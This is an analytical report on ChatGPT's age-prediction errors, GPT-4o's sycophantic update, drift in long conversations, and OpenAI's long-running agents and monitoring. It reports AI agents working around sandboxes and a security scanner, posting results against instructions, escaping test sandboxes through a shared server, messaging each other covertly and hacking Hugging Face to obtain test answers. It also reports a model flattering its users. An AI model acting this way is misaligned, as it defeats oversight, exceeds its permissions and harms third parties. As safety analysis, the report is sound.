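In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. If that rate held across 100 million weekly users under 18, the system would have misclassified about 12 million of them. OpenAI told the newspaper that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Neither point establishes that 12% is acceptable, because the harm from misclassifying a teenager depends on what ChatGPT then shows them.

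It is unclear how OpenAI measured the rate. Engadget says the system made this many errors "at one point", The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says "at times", and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the figure without either qualification. None explains which users OpenAI tested, how it knew their real ages or what threshold it used.

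The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports a different figure, an error rate of about 10% in internal testing, which it takes to mean one in ten users. This may be the same result, rounded, but an error rate across all users is not the same measure as the share of minors missed, because most users are adults.

These details could change the estimate of 12 million considerably. If half of the 100 million gave their real ages, OpenAI would already have put them in the teen version, and a 12% miss rate among the rest would affect 6 million. But the miss rate could be higher than average for teenagers who claim to be adults, because stated age is one of the signals the system uses. The harm also depends on the teenagers' ages, since mistaking a 17-year-old for an adult would generally do less harm than mistaking a 13-year-old for one.

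The reports also don't say how often adults are mistaken for minors, and without that rate nobody can judge whether OpenAI chose a sensible threshold. Suppose OpenAI could halve the share of minors it misses, from 12% to 6%, by wrongly restricting 10% of adults instead of 5%. With 100 million minors and 700 million adults, the stricter setting would protect 6 million more minors and wrongly restrict 35 million more adults. It would be better if missing a minor did more than about six times as much harm as wrongly restricting an adult.

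### The postponed adult mode

The error rate mattered especially because OpenAI planned to let adults use ChatGPT for erotica. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the plan in October 2025 and said the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the feature again to focus on other work, and later that month the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. In September, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's limits on erotic content remained in place.

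OpenAI had also narrowed the plan. In January, The Independent's *ChatGPT will now predict your age* said adult mode was expected to cover images and video as well as text. By March, the company reportedly intended to allow only text at launch. This would have limited what teenagers misclassified as adults could see, without reducing how many were misclassified.

The 12% figure alone probably didn't stop the release, because even a perfect age check wouldn't have resolved most of the other objections. OpenAI's council of eight advisers on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan in January, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would gain access. The Next Web reports that some investors saw little upside and that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that engineers struggled to filter out. OpenAI said it wanted long-term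 research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

It still shows how the same error rate can be tolerable for one feature and not for another. Before age prediction, a teenager who claimed to be an adult got the adult version. If the system misses 12% of these teenagers, the other 88% get protection they didn't have before, and the missed ones are no worse off unless their parents supervise them less because they trust the system. With adult mode, the same misses would add a new harm by giving teenagers access to erotica that ChatGPT had previously refused to everyone.

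Wrongly blocking an adult from erotica also does less harm, because they lose one optional feature, while an adult wrongly placed in the teen version faces restrictions on many subjects. Both differences favour a stricter threshold for adult mode. OpenAI could use the age estimate to decide who gets the ordinary adult version but require an identity check for erotica, so only people who wanted it would have to verify. Reports conflict on what OpenAI planned. Reuters recalled Altman's comments about allowing mature content for users who verify their age, whereas The Next Web says the company relied on age prediction instead of hard identity checks.

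Twelve million is also not a forecast of how many minors would have used adult mode, since many would never have looked for it. But those who did look would probably have been more willing than other minors to lie about their age, so the system might have missed more than 12% of them.

### An outside test

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that assesses media and technology for children, tested whether ChatGPT would recognise teenagers using adult accounts. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts over a week about subjects such as starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in a reply, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

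OpenAI classifies accounts, not individual messages, so the 1,000 prompts don't amount to 1,000 trials. But if the system independently missed 12% of teenagers, it would miss both of two test accounts only about 1.4% of the time. The miss rate may be much higher for new accounts whose owners claim to be adults, or a week may be too short for signals based on patterns of use. The testers may also have used the accounts at times or in ways that weren't typical of teenagers. The result is therefore a poor guide to the overall miss rate, but it is good evidence that plainly stating an age in a conversation may not be enough to trigger the protections.

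That weakness looks fairly easy to fix. OpenAI could ask for verification when a user repeatedly claims to be 13. This check would sometimes flag a novelist or a parent typing a child's question, but these adults could correct the error.

OpenAI told Marketplace that most of Common Sense's testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). That might help explain why parents received no alerts about some dangerous conversations, but not why the adult accounts never switched. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, Common Sense had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched, and it stood by its results. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the tests (Engadget, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT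 for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

Common Sense also tested accounts registered to teenagers, which helps show what protections a teenager misclassified as an adult loses. The teen version refused explicit sexual role play. But when reviewers thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, the teen version named a hotline in only 23% of responses, down from 33% before the August launch. Misclassifying a teenager may therefore matter a great deal for exposure to sexual content but much less for getting help in a crisis.

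Regulators have so far focused on broader harms. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Ahead of Adult Content* describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation into how OpenAI's chatbots may affect children and teenagers. According to *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* in The Indian Express, eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Neither action has produced a finding about the accuracy of age prediction.

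Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, published when the teen version launched, supported the idea of a separate experience for minors. After testing the teen version, the group called on OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until the protections worked. Under that limit, OpenAI would still need a way to recognise teenagers, and those who now give their real ages would have a reason to lie. Fowler suggests either identifying teenagers much faster or requiring stronger age checks before giving users access. Stronger checks would probably catch more teenagers, but they could require selfies or identity documents from hundreds of millions of adults, most of whom the present system may already classify correctly.

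## GPT-4o's flattery and drift in long conversations

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, markedly more *sycophantic*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed that something was wrong, but the company released the update anyway and withdrew it within days.

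### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault arose. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses to prompts, and OpenAI scores them with several *reward signals* for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory.

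Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

A small shift in the weights given to training signals can change a model's behaviour. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. With equal weights, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.75. If the main signal's weight falls from 50% to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.76, and training starts to favour flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

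Before release, OpenAI tested the combined model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and people seemed to like the update. But none of the tests required for release specifically measured flattery, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

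The remaining evidence came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results from tests and users over these impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

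### Why the testers' unease deserved more weight

The user trial provided little evidence about flattery, although it looked strong because it involved real people. People who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly, so a sycophantic model was about as likely to get a good result as a sound one. Under Kaur's framework for release decisions, such a result barely changes the odds that a model is faulty. The trial also relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to training, so it was likely to share any bias in them.

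The testers' impressions were vague, but they were judging the model against OpenAI's rules, not by how much they enjoyed using it. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 25% chance of being faulty, up from 10%. If a bad release is five times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release an update only when the chance of a fault is at most about 17%. It should therefore release an update with the average 10% risk but hold one that makes its testers uneasy.

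Three-quarters of the delays under that policy would turn out to be unnecessary, which is the main argument against giving testers a veto. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. In this case, though, a delay would have done little harm because users already had a working version of GPT-4o. OpenAI could have spent a few days finding out what was bothering the testers.

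### The rollback and the new rule

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded from early use and user feedback that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

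ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode. OpenAI attributed the flattery to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI rolled the update back quickly because the fault was visible across many conversations and the company had an earlier version ready. These are two of the conditions for relying on monitoring. The harm was less clearly reversible, since someone the model had encouraged to quit a job or confront a relative might have done so before Sunday. Flattery is also hard to detect in a single conversation because the person receiving it may think the answer is good.

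After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. It now says it will block a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even if A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early and publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

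The new rule corrects the weighting that failed in April, but it doesn't specify how many testers must object or how serious their concerns must be. Whoever approves a launch still has to decide this under commercial pressure. The Decoder notes that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described interactions with real people as competition for ChatGPT. A company that sees its product this way has reason to value an agreeable model, so leaving the standard for blocking a launch undefined is risky.

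A flattery test should also include cases in which the user is right. Otherwise a model could pass by contradicting everyone.

### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

A model that passes tests with short prompts can still behave badly after hours of conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

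The people who most need the safeguard may also be the most exposed to this failure, since someone in distress may spend hours in the same conversation. An average failure rate per message can hide the problem because most messages come from short, ordinary exchanges.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentages of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The percentages are small but represent many people. The table applies them to the 800 million weekly users that Reuters reported in January 2026 and to the 900 million in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026). The last column assumes that the percentages stayed the same.

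| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, of 800 million | People, of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. They are base rates, which don't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress or answered anyone badly. The failure rate is the share of these people who got a harmful or inadequate response.

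Even the base rates are uncertain. OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its methods improve, and that a system sensitive enough to find rare cases will also flag some people who are well. Suppose 0.03% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector flagged 90% of them and 0.043% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, when the true number was 240,000. Missed cases would lower the estimate. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected for either error.

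### What the later improvements leave unknown

OpenAI said in October that an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It didn't give the rate before or after. If 10% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning had previously received such a response each week, the reduction would still leave 42,000 people a week, or 4,200 if only 1% had.

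OpenAI's test scores don't supply the missing rate. The company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its models had handled badly, so the tests are useful for comparing models on hard cases, but their failure rates are much too high to represent ordinary use. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92% in difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, and from 77% to 91% in those about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations.

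Clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A 92% score from an automated grader therefore measures how well a model follows OpenAI's guidelines, and experts may still disagree about whether some of its responses were right. But the clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject.

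In February 2026 OpenAI said it was introducing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It also reported that a court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding in California. Those cases could eventually produce evidence about individual failures that isn't available from averages.

The next major change came in May. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes *safety summaries*, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Without them, ChatGPT could miss the risk when a user mentions suicidal thoughts in one conversation and asks a seemingly harmless question about medication in the next.

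OpenAI reported that, with its May updates, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures are also hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% relative improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, leaving four responses in ten unsafe, or from 64% to 96%.

### Finding drift inside a model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of drift in the internal activity of three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They treated the helpful assistant that users normally meet as one of many characters a model can play, and measured how far the model had moved away from it.

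The researchers asked each model to play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five instructions, producing 1,200 answers. Another model removed the answers that didn't fit the role. The researchers then averaged the model's activations over the remaining answers to get a typical pattern of activity for each role, and did the same for the model's ordinary behaviour. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the ordinary pattern and called the resulting direction the *Assistant Axis*.

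Projecting an answer's activations onto this direction gives a number that is higher when the model behaves more like its usual self. To check that the direction affects behaviour, the researchers shifted the models' activations along it. When they told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they shifted its activations away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo.

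The researchers then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI model playing the user. The models mostly stayed close to their usual behaviour in coding and writing conversations, but drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The messages that caused the most drift included emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice.

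The drift depended mainly on what the user said, not on the length of the conversation. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, and the researchers concluded that this message mattered more than the model's previous position. In one conversation, Qwen agreed to play a broker of inside information and answered several unethical requests. After the user asked ordinary practical questions, the model moved back towards its usual position and refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns.

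*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) instead discusses studies in which models followed their original instructions less closely as conversations grew, possibly because the instructions received a shrinking share of the model's attention. One study found significant drift within eight rounds. Both explanations may be right, since they concern different kinds of behaviour, but they favour different safeguards. A developer can intervene after a fixed number of messages if length is the problem, but if content matters more, that rule will interrupt many harmless coding sessions and may come too late for a person who discloses a crisis in the third message.

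Moving away from the usual Assistant persona doesn't always lead to harm. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. The model's distance from the Assistant after the first turn correlated only moderately with whether it complied, and similar experiments on the other models also gave correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more likely to help with the request. An alarm based on distance alone would therefore interrupt harmless role play as well as dangerous drift. It would miss few harmful answers of this kind, because the models very rarely gave them when they were close to the Assistant.

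### Capping compared with constant steering

A developer could push a model towards the Assistant end all the time. This is *constant steering*, and it changes every answer, including those that were already fine. Lu and colleagues proposed *activation capping*, which sets a minimum position on the axis and intervenes only when the model falls below it. If h is the model's activation, v is the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ is the minimum, the rule is

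h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position. If the minimum is 10, the rule leaves a position of 12 unchanged and raises a position of 7 by 3. Constant steering by 3 would also raise 7 to 10, but it would needlessly push 12 to 15.

The researchers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-playing data and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, which supported the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary.

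Even the higher figure, a 60% reduction, would leave many attacks succeeding. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. If the success rate started at 80%, 32% of attacks would still work after the reduction. The 60% figure may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many settings and reported the best one.

Capping may also intervene more often than you would expect from its description. The chosen minimum was close to the ordinary Assistant's average position, so a substantial share of normal activity probably fell slightly below it. Those corrections would be small, which may explain why performance didn't suffer. A lower minimum would leave more normal behaviour unchanged but allow more drift, which is the same tradeoff as in setting a classifier's decision threshold.

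Anthropic says that capping prevented about as much harm as constant steering, and that constant steering risks damaging a model's abilities. The main results don't measure that damage, but a study of related methods does. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed two models to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion. They compared constant steering with two methods that act only when a word's activation falls on the wrong side of a boundary.

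All three methods restored most of the desired behaviour. On Llama 3.3 70B, honesty scores reached roughly 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion scores 71 to 78. The constant push reduced the models' general abilities the most and made them repeat themselves heavily over several turns. One selective method preserved ability well throughout, while the other reduced it somewhat when steering Llama towards honesty. The selective methods move activations past the boundary instead of only up to a minimum, so the results don't measure capping, but they support the idea that leaving acceptable activations alone prevents nearly as much harm with less damage.

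Lu and colleagues replayed several distressing conversations with capping switched on. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Without capping, Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model responded more cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another conversation, Llama had supported a user's suicidal thoughts, but with capping it recognised them as signs of serious distress. These examples show that capping can improve a model's responses, but there are few of them, and the researchers used them to help confirm their choice of settings.

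The method isn't ready to replace other safeguards. The researchers tested it on models that were smaller than the leading commercial ones and had no reasoning training, and they describe using it in a live product as an open problem. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that minimums set in English don't transfer to other languages. If a model's normal position in some language lies below the English minimum, capping will in effect constantly steer its ordinary answers in that language. A developer would have to measure harm and lost ability separately in each language.

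### Reminders and over-correction

Developers can also correct drift by inserting a reminder into the conversation, which doesn't require access to the model's activations. Anthropic added such reminders to long conversations with Claude, and some users complained that the reminders made Claude cold or suspicious.

A reminder triggered by length alone will mostly reach people who don't need it. If 1% of people in long conversations are in distress, it will reach 99 others for each person it might help. A slightly cooler tone does little harm to someone fixing a spreadsheet. Over-correction matters more to a novelist whose AI collaborator starts questioning their state of mind, and it could discourage people in distress, whom the safeguard is meant to protect, from continuing to talk.

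The model uses OpenAI's safety summaries more narrowly, only for serious concerns. OpenAI tested whether they made ordinary conversations worse and found no meaningful difference in user preference. User preference is better evidence here than it was in April 2025, when it misled OpenAI, because people are more likely to notice and dislike unwarranted caution than flattery. Average preference could still hide harm to a small group. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, and a false note about someone's state of mind could make the model needlessly guarded in later conversations.

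A correction for drift may not need to be frequent or elaborate. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied drift in long coding sessions donated by developers. They copied a session at different points, asked each copy a few unrelated questions and then discarded it, so the questions couldn't affect the original. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length. In a representative session, 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like behaviour. The change often appeared by the first measurement and didn't grow steadily afterwards.

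The researchers then inserted a short exchange that reminded the model of its role and gave an example of the expected kind of answer. One insertion restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured, and the effect didn't detectably fade over the periods they tested. Comparisons with placebo exchanges suggested that the interruption itself accounted for much of the effect, perhaps more than the wording did. If this also holds for ordinary conversations, developers could try brief, neutral reminders before stern ones. But the study measured manner in coding sessions, so it doesn't show that one reminder would restore a safeguard against self-harm.

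### Drift that isn't worth preventing

Some of the drift in Ding and colleagues' study was almost harmless. A model asked for its favourite programming language in a new conversation typically replied that it had no preferences, but after a long coding session it might name Python and praise the language's quick feedback. That answer may slightly mislead a programmer about the model's nature, but it is unlikely to hurt one who asked in passing.

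The surest way to prevent this drift would be to restart the session regularly, but that would also delete what the agent had learned about the task. Ding and colleagues found that models used their tools more accurately when they continued the same task with the long history in place, which they attribute to the retained context and not to the drift. An operator who restarted sessions to stop a model from naming a favourite language would make its work worse to remove a trivial fault. This example comes from research, not from a developer's recorded decision, but the threshold rule clearly favours tolerating the drift because each occurrence does almost no harm.

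Whether the drift is tolerable also depends on whether it breaks something. In conversations without tools, the long histories also made some models ignore an instruction to reply with a single command and no introduction. A person can skip an extra sentence, but a program that expects only a command may fail or run the wrong text. The operator can leave the stated preferences alone and have ordinary software check the format of each reply before using it.

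## OpenAI's long-running agents and the limits of monitoring

An agent that works for hours or days without supervision has time to turn a small departure from its instructions into a serious one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave its staff such an agent, withdrew it and then restored it. OpenAI also discovered that other agents had escaped from its tests and attacked another company. In September, it released one new model and refused to release the next. It justified several of these decisions by citing its ability to monitor the agents and step in.

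### An agent withdrawn and restored

OpenAI built an internal model to work on its own for very long periods, and in May announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a limited number of staff used the model, it often kept looking for a way around sandbox restrictions that blocked it. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI's tests before internal release had not caught this behaviour.

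In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. In another incident, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around it and stated this aim openly in its reasoning and its comments to the user.

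A series of steps that each look acceptable can still lead to something the user would never have approved. OpenAI therefore paused internal use and built a monitor that checks the agent's *trajectory*, the whole sequence of its actions in a session, for signs that it is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, wrote new tests based on the incidents and made it easier for users to inspect the agent's actions.

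OpenAI tested the safeguards by putting the model back into a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity, but it didn't publish the counts. If the replays had contained 30 serious actions and the safeguards had caught them all, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would still be about 10%, by the rule of three. The test also covered only the kinds of failure that someone had already noticed.

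Some of the low-severity misses could have been worse. In one, the agent connected to several of its user's other machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to connect to other employees' machines. In another, it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it rated these actions by the harm they did or the harm they could have done. A rating based on actual harm would understate the risk, because a similar command might not time out next time.

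OpenAI restored limited internal access under continued monitoring. The first safeguards were conservative, and OpenAI later adjusted them to interrupt legitimate work less often. In its 20 July post, several weeks after restoring access, it said it had seen no serious circumvention in that time. This is encouraging, but OpenAI probably wouldn't know about any circumvention that the monitor missed. It also didn't publish a failure rate or type of incident that would lead it to withdraw access again.

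### What limited use can reveal

OpenAI argues that the episode supports *iterative deployment*, in which a developer gives a system to a few users, watches how it behaves and fixes problems before expanding access. Its main reason is that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do in real work.

The argument is strongest for failures that are too rare to appear in tests. If an agent fails seriously once in 10,000 sessions, 1,000 test sessions have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. If staff then use the agent for 20,000 sessions, it has about an 86% chance of failing at least once, and a good monitor would probably detect the failure.

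But every failure discovered this way has already happened. OpenAI quickly closed the submission on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen the agent's method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The method was a harmless improvement to a training technique. If the agent had posted a password or a customer's data, closing the submission would not have undone the harm.

Iterative deployment is therefore a good reason to accept failures whose first occurrence is tolerable. It supports limited use more strongly than wide release, because wider use exposes more failures but also means those failures can harm more people before the developer fixes them.

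### The sandbox that had a way out

On the day OpenAI published its post, it found evidence that its agents had carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack came from internal tests of hacking ability, not from the staff's use of the long-running model. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to exploit flaws in software. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. Switching them off was defensible only if the agents couldn't get out of their sandboxes.

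The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software from a shared internal server that was connected to the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the server and used it to reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that blocking direct access "proved insufficient" when agents could exploit shared services.

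Agents could learn of each other's discoveries through the messages, so a low failure rate per agent offered little protection. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, and the others can then follow. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the set-up and standing instructions used in ChatGPT can make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tests. A hundredfold reduction in each agent's chance would lower the 63% in the example to about 1%.

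Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They mainly aimed to cheat on the test by finding its solutions. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Many agents kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had obtained the answer.

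OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the shared server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI secured and rebuilt the server, but cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July and agents were back on the internet the next day.

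OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents worked together. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the decisions in May and June to let the work continue, so the public account of those decisions comes mainly from OpenAI.

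OpenAI says it wasn't running its *chain of thought* monitors on these tests. These monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at detecting that kind of behaviour, so the result doesn't show how well they would detect an unfamiliar attack. The alert of 27 June also shows that a warning does little good if the people who receive it let the work continue.

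### An hour to intervene

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

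Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. She argued that the important thing is whether companies take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not whether they delay for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that nothing guarantees companies will take enough time, partly because of market pressure.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small classifiers now check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring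 adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

In June, staff let the agent continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule corrects this important weakness by requiring them to have a good reason to let it continue. It will also interrupt harmless research more often, since staff must pause the work whenever they can't settle the question in time.

If staff meet both limits, they will pause an agent within about an hour of the monitor flagging a problem. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't begin stopping the tests until 19 July, and by then the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own networks. Under the formula for harm before correction, if harm accumulated steadily, a delay of one hour instead of the eight days from 11 to 19 July would reduce it by a factor of 192, but only if the monitor flagged the attack as soon as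 it began.

A capable agent can also do a lot in an hour. The long-running model took about that long to find the weakness in its sandbox and reach GitHub. A monitor could have prevented the post if it had detected the search for a weakness early enough, but an alert about the post itself would have come too late. OpenAI is developing a way to end tests automatically when staff don't respond, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

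### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

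These limits mainly address misuse by people. An agent that exceeds its instructions still has the underlying ability, so OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, users may then review the action and decide whether to continue. This review is not available when software uses Astra through the API, so the task stops.

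OpenAI expects the monitor to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks that have no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Even if the monitor wrongly stopped only one action in 10,000, a task with 5,000 actions would have about a 39% chance of at least one interruption. Frequent false alarms could also lead users to approve paused actions by habit, as many did with Claude Code's permission prompts.

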